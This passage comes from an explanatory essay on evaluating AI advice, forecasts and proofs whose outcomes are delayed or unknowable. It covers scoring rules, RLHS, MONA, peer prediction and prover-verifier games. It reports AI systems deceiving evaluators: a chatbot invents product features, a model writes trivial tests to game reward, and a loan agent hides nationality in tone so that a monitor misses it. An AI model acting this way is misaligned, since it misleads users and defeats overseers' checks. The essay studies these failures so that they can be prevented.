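which is the height at $q$ of the straight line that touches the bowl at $p$. That line lies below the bowl everywhere except where it touches, so she earns most by reporting $p = q$. Choosing $G(p) = -p(1-p)$ gives the Brier rule.

A forecaster can be honest without being skilled. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have had a loss of 0.21 (half the figure Brier prints), the lowest possible from repeating one number. The ten actual forecasts had a loss of about 0.10, because the forecaster could partly tell the wet days from the dry ones.

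### Ratings before and after the outcome

In January, a rater can judge the harbour forecast only by how it sounds. If she prefers an adviser who says 90% to one who says 70%, a system trained on her ratings will forecast 90% even when its evidence supports 70%.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found a similar problem with shopping advice. They trained chatbots to advise customers who couldn't see the products' features. In the standard version, a language model played the customer and rated the chatbot straight after the conversation. In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the simulated customer decided what to buy, a language model simulated how the purchase turned out, and the customer then rated the chatbot.

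The ratings were compared with a measure called true utility. A customer who buys nothing gets 0, and one whose purchase lacks the feature she needs gets −1. If the purchase has the feature, she gets the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings instead gave a rating of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. In one conversation, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three on offer had it, but the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did.

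Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots of both kinds on 200 people, who rated the advice twice:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, participants could hardly tell the two apart. (Those who bought nothing never learned more about the products they had passed over.)

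RLHS works because the chatbot's claims don't enter the simulation of the outcome, so the chatbot gains nothing by convincing a customer that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't. According to Liang and colleagues, this holds even if the simulator makes mistakes. When they used the chatbot's own underlying model as the simulator, true utility was 0.12, lower than with the larger model but far better than −0.71.

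This removes a reason to mislead the evaluator, but it doesn't correct errors that the system and the simulator share. In the shop, the products' features were in a table, so simulating the outcome mostly meant comparing a product with a requirement. For the thirty-year coastal plan, the simulator would have to forecast storms. Suppose the planning system and the simulator learned from the same records, and both estimate a 5% chance of a disastrous flood when the real chance is 20%. The simulation would show a dry city in 95 runs out of 100. Residents would approve a sea wall that is too low, and they would have been more cautious without the simulation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage processes will need more adaptive simulation.

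### Training on questions that have resolved

Developers can avoid the simulator by using events that have already happened. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) took questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. They gave a fairly small language model each question with news headlines from before a chosen date, and used the negative Brier loss as its reward. On 1,265 later questions, the average loss was 0.190 for the best version, which combined seven forecasts, and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model. The market's prices had a lower loss than both, at 0.151.

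Using a proper scoring rule didn't by itself produce honest forecasts. A common training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and rescales their rewards so that they have the same spread on every question. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model answers 0.9 once and 1.0 once. The 1.0 answer scores 0.01 higher if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't, so 0.9 is better on average. Rescaling makes those two gaps the same size, so 1.0 becomes better on average because it scores higher nine times out of ten. One model that Turtel and colleagues trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the rescaling the share was 7.9%, although some answers turned into Chinese or gibberish until the researchers added penalties for that.

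The same company, Lightning Rod Labs, later used the logarithmic rule. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a model on 5,120 questions with horizons from days to several weeks. The training lowered the model's Brier loss from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. A model about seven times larger that did not have this training scored 0.211.

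In both projects, someone else had collected the news for the model. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to do its own searching. It reports a loss of 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference small enough to be luck. Scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, so the 0.254 doesn't mean this model is worse than the earlier ones. But if the scale is the one used above, always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than both models.

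### How good AI forecasters are, and how far ahead they look

In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that humans still forecast better than AI systems, and projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The gap closed faster than projected. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its benchmark. On 5 September an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours on it.

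The people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) gives a more direct comparison. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, but if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. Four of the professionals outscored every individual bot. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* claims that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions, and these results make "equal" a safer claim than "beat".

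These results cover short periods, four months in the Cup's case, and forecasts are usually less accurate for more distant events. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which the best human forecasters judged events 300 days away about as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. A forecaster at the startup Mantic told the newspaper that he thinks people still have an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

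AI systems will answer long-range questions even when the outcome may never be known. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. The system gave a 7% chance, and its answer included a note that the question may never resolve because the United States doesn't routinely count colds.

### Good decisions with bad luck

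Outcome bias is psychologists' term for judging a decision by its result. Proper scoring rules don't remove it from single cases, because they favour honesty only on average. Suppose two forecasters face events that each have a 70% chance of happening, and one reports 0.7 while the other reports 0.9. After one event, the overconfident forecaster has the better score 70% of the time. After 84 independent events, the honest forecaster has the better score about 98% of the time.

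An approval-based definition applies to each output rather than to average results. Suppose a system recommends a treatment that works for 90% of patients, and no alternative works nearly as often. If acceptable advice is whatever the patient approves in hindsight, the same advice based on the same evidence is acceptable for the patients it helps and unacceptable for the rest. By the same standard, a reckless plan that leaves a district undefended against storms becomes acceptable if no storm arrives.

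One could instead define acceptability by the average hindsight rating over many similar cases. That works well for the treatment, but someone has to decide which cases are similar, and a city has only one coastal plan. The definition could also follow Christiano and have evaluators ask only whether the advice was reasonable given what the system knew. Evaluators would then have to treat the outcome only as evidence about the advice, which may be hard if they have just watched their street flood.

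### Waiting until 2056

Even an average score can include only forecasts whose outcomes are known. Suppose a developer's system makes 100 thirty-year forecasts a year, starting in January 2026. By the end of 2056, it will have made 3,100, but evaluators will be able to score only the 100 from 2026. If it had made four-month forecasts at the same rate, they could score more than 3,000.

A hundred forecasts about one coast may not be enough, even though 84 questions would separate the two forecasters above. Those 84 questions were independent, whereas the hundred forecasts all depend on how fast the sea rises, and one mistake about that could make most of them wrong. The scores would also describe a system from 2026 that nobody would still be using. If the developer used the scores to correct the system, the results showing whether the correction had worked would arrive in 2086 or later.

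The city could ask for forecasts that resolve sooner, such as the cost of the first stretch of wall or the sea level in 2031. These are worth having, and a system that gets them badly wrong shouldn't be planning for 2056. But an early look can miss most of what matters. Liang and colleagues prove that judging after $N$ steps comes close to judging with complete hindsight as $N$ grows, with an error of at most

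$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible values of a single step, and $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If the steps are years and the city discounts by 3% a year, $\gamma = 0.97$. After five years, $0.97^6$, or 83%, of the total weight still falls on later years. A system trained on judgments made after five years could learn to prefer plans whose costs come in year six.

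Hindsight approval isn't available in 2026, when the council must choose what to build, and disapproval in 2056 won't restore the homes that flooded in 2040. Liang and colleagues used simulated consequences partly because exposing people to real ones is ethically difficult.

Advice also differs from forecasting because it changes what happens. Turtel and colleagues train on events outside the model's control, so the model can score better only by forecasting better. An adviser whose reward depends on how residents feel in ten years could also improve its score by keeping bad news from them. The agent in *MONA* avoids learning such tricks because it never learns from outcomes.

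### Testing on the past

A developer might test a current model by asking it to make thirty-year forecasts as if it were 1996, because the outcomes are now known. But the model's training data includes text about the years since, a problem researchers call leakage. Leakage can enter a test in several ways.

The most obvious way for the outcome to leak into a forecast is through the model's training data. Turtel and colleagues (2026) used only events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, which works for a horizon of weeks. A thirty-year test would need a model trained only on text written by the end of 1996, and few of today's methods would work with so little text.

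The choice of test questions can also leak answers. Suppose a question from 2025 asks whether a minister will resign before 2030. If it appears in a set of questions that had resolved by 2026, she has almost certainly resigned, because a "no" couldn't be settled until 2030. Turtel and colleagues (2025) therefore kept only test questions whose original closing date had passed. They also used another model to look for misdated news articles that might have revealed the answer.

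Forecasting events that haven't happened yet avoids these problems. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system for training on such live questions, and Metaculus runs its tournaments on them. But nobody can score a thirty-year forecast until the thirty years have passed.

### Who approves in hindsight

For the harbour forecast, hindsight approval looks like delayed ground truth. In May the evaluator sees whether the harbour flooded and applies a formula, which sets the score even if she thought the forecast sounded wise. A defender of approval can point out that people chose the formula, but that doesn't make the score a matter of approval. People also chose the rules of chess, and whether a position is checkmate doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

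People, or machines acting for them, still decide what the question means and what happened. In the 2026 study by Turtel and colleagues, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash read later news and decided whether each event had occurred. The researchers discarded the questions it couldn't answer with high confidence. Its mistakes added noise, and a forecaster could lose points for being right. Such a mistake is still an error about the world, because Gemini's approval doesn't determine whether the event occurred.

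The thirty-year plan is different, because residents who know exactly how it turned out may still disagree about whether it was good. Measurements therefore can't fully replace their approval in 2056. But the plan will have affected who those residents are. Families from the districts that the city gave up will have moved away, and newcomers who like living behind a wall will have moved in. A definition based on hindsight approval has to specify whether E is the people who live in the city in 2056 or everyone who lived there when the council voted, including those who had to leave.

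## Judging plans that are never tried and questions that are never settled

In 2056 the city's residents will know how its coastal plan turned out, but not how the rejected plans would have turned out, because the city can carry out only one. Other questions, such as whether the sailor sang, will never be answered. Evaluators can't score rejected plans or answers to such questions against an outcome, so they need some other basis for judging them.

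### Forecasts about a plan the city doesn't build

Suppose an adviser believes that plan A has a 0.6 chance of succeeding and plan B a 0.1 chance. The city will build whichever plan she rates higher, then score her forecast for that plan by its Brier loss. If she is honest, the city builds A, and her expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she claims that A has only a 0.05 chance but is honest about B, the city builds B and never discovers the lie, since it never tries A. Her expected loss is then only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, because a plan that is very likely to fail is easier to forecast.

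*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of a market that pays forecasters for improving on the previous forecast. The market gives solar power a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind power 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports this, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't change the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

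Their repair is to give every option some chance of being tried and to divide each score by that chance. Suppose the city builds the plan with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. If $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the expected losses on the two forecasts, an honest adviser's total expected loss is

$$0.9 \times \frac{\ell_A}{0.9} + 0.1 \times \frac{\ell_B}{0.1} = \ell_A + \ell_B.$$

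If she lies, the 0.9 and the 0.1 change places, but they still cancel. She can no longer gain by steering the choice, so her best policy is to be accurate about both plans:

| Forecasts for A and B | Plan the city favours | Expected loss, city always builds the favoured plan | Expected loss, repaired scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.1 (honest) | A | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 and 0.1 | B | 0.09 | 0.63 |

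The drawback is that the city must sometimes build a plan it expects to fail. In this example, that lowers its chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55. It could build the worse plan only once in a thousand times, but it would then have to multiply the adviser's loss on that plan by a thousand. Chen and colleagues prove that a market needs this randomness, because forecasters have no reason to be accurate about an option that nobody will ever test. The adviser must also believe that the city would build whichever plan it draws, which is hard to believe when that plan has only a 10% chance of saving the harbour.

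The city could ask for a recommendation instead. If it pays the adviser only when the plan succeeds, she does best by recommending A, and the city needn't randomise. But this payment gives her no reason to be honest about how likely A is to succeed. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to keep the forecasts and avoid the randomness by using other people's forecasts in place of the outcomes that nobody observes.

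### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also affect the event it is about. Most work on scoring rules assumes that it doesn't, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop the assumption. In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability $p$ that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability then becomes

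$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

A forecast $p$ is honest if $f(p) = p$. The forecasts 10%, 60% and 90% all meet this condition, and each is accurate once the newspaper has published it.

Under the Brier rule, the AI scores best by announcing that a run is certain. This exaggerates the risk and also makes a run more likely, raising its probability to 94.6%. The AI's expected loss is then only 0.054, compared with 0.09 if it announces 10% or 90% and 0.24 if it announces 60%.

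For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that other scoring rules can bring the best report arbitrarily close to an honest one if the forecast's influence is limited. These rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. For example, an expert might earn millions of dollars for precision near 2/3 but only a few cents for precision near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this.

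Another approach is to train the system to match the probability that its previous forecast produced, without rewarding it for changing that probability. In the bank example, a system that started at 55% would drift down to 10%, and one that started at 65% would drift up to 90%. The first would leave the bank fairly safe, and the second would probably ruin it. Each forecast would be accurate if the newspaper published it, so someone has to choose between them by deciding which outcome is preferable, not by checking them against ground truth. Similarly, an AI system's forecast that a city district will be empty by 2040 could come true because families read it and leave.

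### Reading a plan that branches

Evaluators could try to judge a plan by reading it instead of asking for forecasts. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, argues that this won't work for the most ambitious plans, such as those meant to protect humanity from dangerous AI, partly because people can't tell what some outputs do. If a system prints a long DNA sequence with a statement that it codes for a protein factory, readers would struggle to confirm that the sequence does that and nothing else.

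He also argues that a real plan has branches. A system might propose to build a laboratory, run experiments, and decide what to make after thinking about the results. The plan's later steps don't exist yet, so nobody can read them. A coastal plan with ten decision points and three possible findings at each has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ paths, and a written version will describe only a few. Someone who approves the line "choose the height of the wall after the 2031 survey" is approving whatever the system will choose. To do that reasonably, she has to trust how the system thinks and what it counts as good, and she can't judge either by reading the plan.

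One reply is that evaluators can approve each step when it comes up, instead of the whole tree. By then, the survey results are in and most of the other branches no longer matter. MONA, the Google DeepMind training method, works this way. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this stops agents from learning multi-step plans that exploit their overseers.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests, so it earned high reward for bad code. Under MONA, the reward for passing the tests didn't influence how the model learned to write them. The overseer gave the same feedback in both cases, but the model trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better code, as measured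 by separate tests.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances as a cause for concern. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The MONA agent decided about as well as is possible without using nationality.

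The overseer has to judge a step before seeing its results. When Farquhar and colleagues instead had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and based approval on how well the copy did, the agent went back to hiding nationality. They therefore prefer foresight to the hindsight ratings used in RLHS, at least for future systems much more capable than people.

MONA addresses only part of Soares's argument, because approving one step at a time doesn't help if a single step is the DNA sequence. The model in the programming task could still have cheated in one step, by writing code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Developers have to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and very capable systems might do a lot of damage even in a small step. MONA would also probably keep an agent from learning surprising moves like AlphaGo's. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues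 didn't recommend MONA for the systems of that time, because the harm those systems could do was still limited.

### Scoring answers against other answers

Step-by-step approval can't help with a question that nobody will ever settle. For such questions, economists and computer scientists have proposed peer prediction, which scores each answer by how well it predicts other people's answers.

Suppose two engineers, Ann and Ben, each test a different part of an unreadable flood-gate design. Half of such designs are sound, and each engineer's finding is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's. A third party, who needn't understand flood gates, states how likely Ben's answer is before and after hearing Ann's. Ann's score is

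$$\ln \Pr(\text{Ben's answer} \mid \text{Ann's answer}) - \ln \Pr(\text{Ben's answer}).$$

If Ann finds the design sound, there is a 68% chance that Ben will too, so she expects to score about 0.07 if she calls it sound and −0.21 if she lies. If she called every design sound, her answers would carry no information and she would score 0.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even when the third party was a model about sixty times smaller. A small model asked to judge answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction kept working when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. These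 results are encouraging, but the researchers measured truthfulness on questions with known answers.

The method rewards answers that help to predict other answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium (nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest) and that no other equilibrium scores higher. The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same probabilities, though a large and varied group can approximately make up for differences. It also assumes that participants either report their private answers or disguise them. If Ann and Ben instead ignored the design and answered according to whether its summary was longer than a page, they would always agree. Once the third party learned this, they would score up to 0.69, ten times the score for honesty.

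Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a guess at how many others will give each answer. It then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted:

$$\text{score} = \ln \frac{\text{actual share giving the answer}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}}$$

If everyone predicts that 20% of engineers will call a wall unsafe and 40% do, "unsafe" scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. "Safe" scores $\ln(0.6/0.8) \approx -0.29$, although most engineers chose it. Honest answers tend to score higher because people who hold a view tend to think it more common than others do. The guarantee assumes that the other respondents are honest and draw the right conclusions from the same starting beliefs. Asking a thousand people about the sailor would also produce a surprisingly common answer, but that answer would reflect their ideas about sailors.

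### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let forecasters report one at a time, each seeing all the earlier reports. After each report the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and the final forecast $r$ takes the place of the outcome for everyone else. Someone who moves the forecast from $q_0$ to $q$ receives

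$$r \ln\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}.$$

If she moves the market from 50% to 70%, she gains 0.17 when it ends at 80% and loses 0.17 when it ends at 40%.

The final forecaster can stand in for the truth because she has seen everyone's reports. The gap before her matters because a forecaster paid according to the next report could gain by exaggerating to sway it. If enough people with their own evidence report in between, that evidence outweighs the earlier forecaster's influence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if forecasters are rational, share the same starting probabilities, and have evidence that is independent given the true answer.

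The 2024 review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* treats this design as a form of peer prediction rather than a true market. It is sceptical of ordinary markets that pay out on their own closing price, which it compares to a bubble "without a fundamental value". Researchers ran one market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took too long, so they paid out on the final prices, which turned out to be right 75% of the time. The review doesn't count this as support for such markets, because the traders had expected real outcomes to settle their bets.

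### Catching contradictions

A single system's answers can also show that something is wrong. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for answers that break rules people understand, even where nobody could say which answers were correct. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get better and then worse, which is impossible for a record. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

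*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a program, ArbitrageForecaster, that uses such contradictions to adjust forecasts. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the harbour will flood and, asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. Changing these to about 55% and 45% improves the model's total logarithmic score by the same small amount whether or not the harbour floods.

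A failed consistency check proves that at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows the truth. Passing proves much less, because the checks test for coherence. A model that gives "he sang" a 99% chance and "he didn't sing" a 1% chance passes, and so does one that gives them 1% and 99%. Coherence would guarantee truth only if every false answer contradicted something else the system said that evaluators also checked.

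### When the peers are copies

Developers would probably use AI systems as the peers, and the cheapest way to get ten is to run ten copies of one model. If ten engineers with independent errors, each right 80% of the time, all call a design sound, the odds that it is sound rise from even to about a million to one ($4^{10}$). If ten equally accurate copies always make the same mistakes, their agreement raises the odds only to four to one, the same as a single copy's answer would.

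Suppose the model's training data contained a false claim that a certain seal never corrodes, and the design depends on that seal. In a self-resolving market, the first copy moves the forecast that the design is sound from 50% to 90%, and the others leave it there. The first copy scores 0.37, the same as if it had evidence that other forecasters confirmed. If one copy identifies the error and reports 10%, but the market still ends at 90%, that copy loses 1.76, whereas it would have lost nothing by repeating 90%. The copies also pass a consistency check if they give the design a 10% chance of being unsound.

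Copies of one model can still be useful as peers. Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B in their training experiment. If most of the copies know the right answer and report it, a lie stands out because it is a poor predictor of what the others say. The danger is a mistake that they all share. Using models from different companies would help to the extent that their mistakes differ, but those models may have encountered the same false claim about the seal.

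## Requiring outputs that people can check, and what it costs

A city could accept only designs that its engineers can check, instead of looking for indirect ways to judge designs they can't read. An engineer who could read the flood-gate design might notice the faulty seal herself, without polling copies of the model that made the mistake. If the system complied with this requirement, the engineers would never face a design they couldn't judge. How much the city would lose depends on how many useful outputs can take a form that people can check, and on how training a system to produce that form affects their quality.

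### Checking, understanding and explaining

Legibility is how easily a person can follow and check an output. People who ask for it may want to check every step or to understand the whole. A certificate helps with checking but not with understanding, and a mathematician can understand how a long proof works without having checked all its calculations.

Others ask only that a system explain its output afterwards in simpler terms. Suppose a system uses 400 measurements to estimate a district's flood risk, then explains that the risk is high because the ground is low and the drains are old. Engineers can follow that explanation, but those two facts may account for very little of the estimate. An explanation is unfaithful if the output doesn't depend on the reasons given, and approving such an explanation gives the engineers little reason to trust the output.

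Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, draw a related distinction between an accurate explanation of how a model reasoned, which can describe bad reasoning, and a legible solution, which lets a reader confirm the answer however the model found it. A system can prove a theorem by one route and write down another without harm, but a similar mismatch in a loan decision can do a lot of harm, because a sound-looking argument about income could hide a decision based on nationality.

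### Training a strong model to convince a weak one

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers and not for legibility. The model became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They judged solutions from before the training reliably, but were slower and less accurate with solutions from later in the training. The decline was worst on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

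The researchers' remedy was a prover-verifier game, which they adapted from a 2021 proposal by Anil and colleagues. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. Depending on its prompt, the prover plays either a helpful role or a sneaky one. Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier on solutions from the original model and from earlier provers, half of them correct, until it tends to score correct ones higher.
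2. They train the prover to convince this verifier. In the helpful role it should be convincing and right, and in the sneaky role convincing and wrong.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material, then start again with fresh copies of both models.

The reward that worked best compares each solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Here is what four solutions with made-up scores would earn in each role:

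| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that the verifier scores below average gets no more reward than a hopeless one, so the prover's correct solutions must also be convincing. Solutions written in the sneaky role give the verifier practice at detecting deception. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single flaw in an otherwise sound argument, such as an equation that doesn't match the wording of the problem.

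The contractors took no part in this training, yet they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, those solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Contractors also found the sneaky solutions harder to catch over time, although this comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

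The size of the verifier mattered. The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases, but the results suggest that training a prover to write for a capable reader doesn't necessarily make its solutions clearer to a less capable one.

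These tests measured how well people check school mathematics in 45 seconds. They don't show whether readers understood the solutions, or how much accuracy a model would lose if it had to make a research proof or a coastal plan checkable. Some of that loss may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting a model reason in any form and then write a separate proof that its answer is correct.

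### When clear writing only persuades

The verifier's score measures how convincing a solution is, and only the answer key ties that score to correctness. Kirchner and colleagues tested how much the key matters by training other provers only to raise the verifier's score. They counted this attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until round 4 of the game. Verifiers ten times larger resisted every attack after the initial round, at least for the 8,000 training steps the researchers tried.

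When a question has no answer key, a rater who rewards clear writing may be no harder to fool than the small verifiers. Training on human feedback has already made some models' wrong answers more convincing.

Mathematicians have had a similar problem checking AI proofs. In the first round of a test called First Proof, they gave AI systems ten lemmas (minor theorems) from their own unpublished papers. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's model appeared to prove five and Google DeepMind's six. But some of the wrong proofs overstated a real result they cited, and others had the crucial mistake buried in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, found these errors hard to catch because nobody who understood the terms would make them. The proofs' command of technical language misled readers, who usually take it as a sign of competence.

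### Correct proofs that teach little

Mathematicians also want legible proofs because they hope to learn from them. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes James Maynard of Oxford, who found it very difficult to get any human understanding out of the 166 pages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the manuscript doesn't show which parts are important and which are routine. Both mathematicians believed that the proof was correct, and Gómez-Serrano thought it could still help the field after serious rewriting.

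Such papers lack what the Fields medalist Terence Tao calls a "penumbra". Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that he uses the word for the insight that surrounds a proof when a person has worked it out. Someone who spends a year on a problem learns which approaches fail and why, and some of that knowledge ends up in the paper. Tao also divides mathematical work into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. He thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two but can't handle the other three stages alone.

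Results can be digested to different degrees. In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture, and Tao wrote a blog post about it. He called that post "a digestion", but called an August post on a counterexample to another conjecture only "a partial digestion" (TagTeam, 2026).

After the Riemann proof came out, mathematicians disagreed about whether anyone should release a proof so early. Hindustan Times reports that Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had published a proof he didn't fully understand. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal argued that Alpöge should have written an intelligible account before announcing the result. Alpöge's explanation, in Business Standard, is that he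 didn't want a "slop writeup" attached to this problem and didn't think he could produce a readable one.

Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." He borrowed Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible proof. (Litt is at the University of Toronto.) In Calegari's view, Alpöge had found the right volume in that library and hadn't claimed to have written it in the traditional way.

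Conrad expects an author to understand a proof before asking others to accept it, even if the proof is correct. This used to be necessary because readers had little else to rely on. Now they can rely on a Lean certificate, and an early release also let other people start simplifying the proof. Both points favour Calegari in this case. Conrad's standard is easier to defend in medicine or materials science, where, as Hindustan Times points out, no software can certify an answer that nobody can explain.

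### How much of the difficulty is removable

Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's prediction that his proof would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published the two shorter versions, which they had made with Claude's help. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that they wrote the 300,000-line version to be readable and the 76,000-line version to be compact. A limit on length alone would have favoured the compact version, which is harder to follow. Because Lean can recheck the proof after every change, editors can make large cuts without worrying that they have broken it.

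Another AI proof has reportedly been shortened even more. In October, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis. Superinteressante reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said a few weeks later that he had condensed the argument to half a page. That is his own claim, and a half-page argument for experts can leave out a great deal that they already know. But if he is right, at least some of the 49 pages were hard to read because of the model's writing rather than the mathematics.

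Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician in Eindhoven, had worked with AI on a 150-page proof of a 1965 conjecture about rearranging objects by swapping neighbours. According to IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026), he then asked a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to start over without seeing the long proof. Within hours it produced two new core ideas, and the proof now takes fewer than 30 pages. Editing the first proof would not have produced the second, because the first was long due to a worse method.

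People can also supply what a model leaves out. When OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, nine outside mathematicians checked, shortened and commented on the proof. One of them, Will Sawin of Princeton, explained why the obvious approach only leads back to Paul Erdős's old bound, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. Tao calls this sort of knowledge the penumbra.

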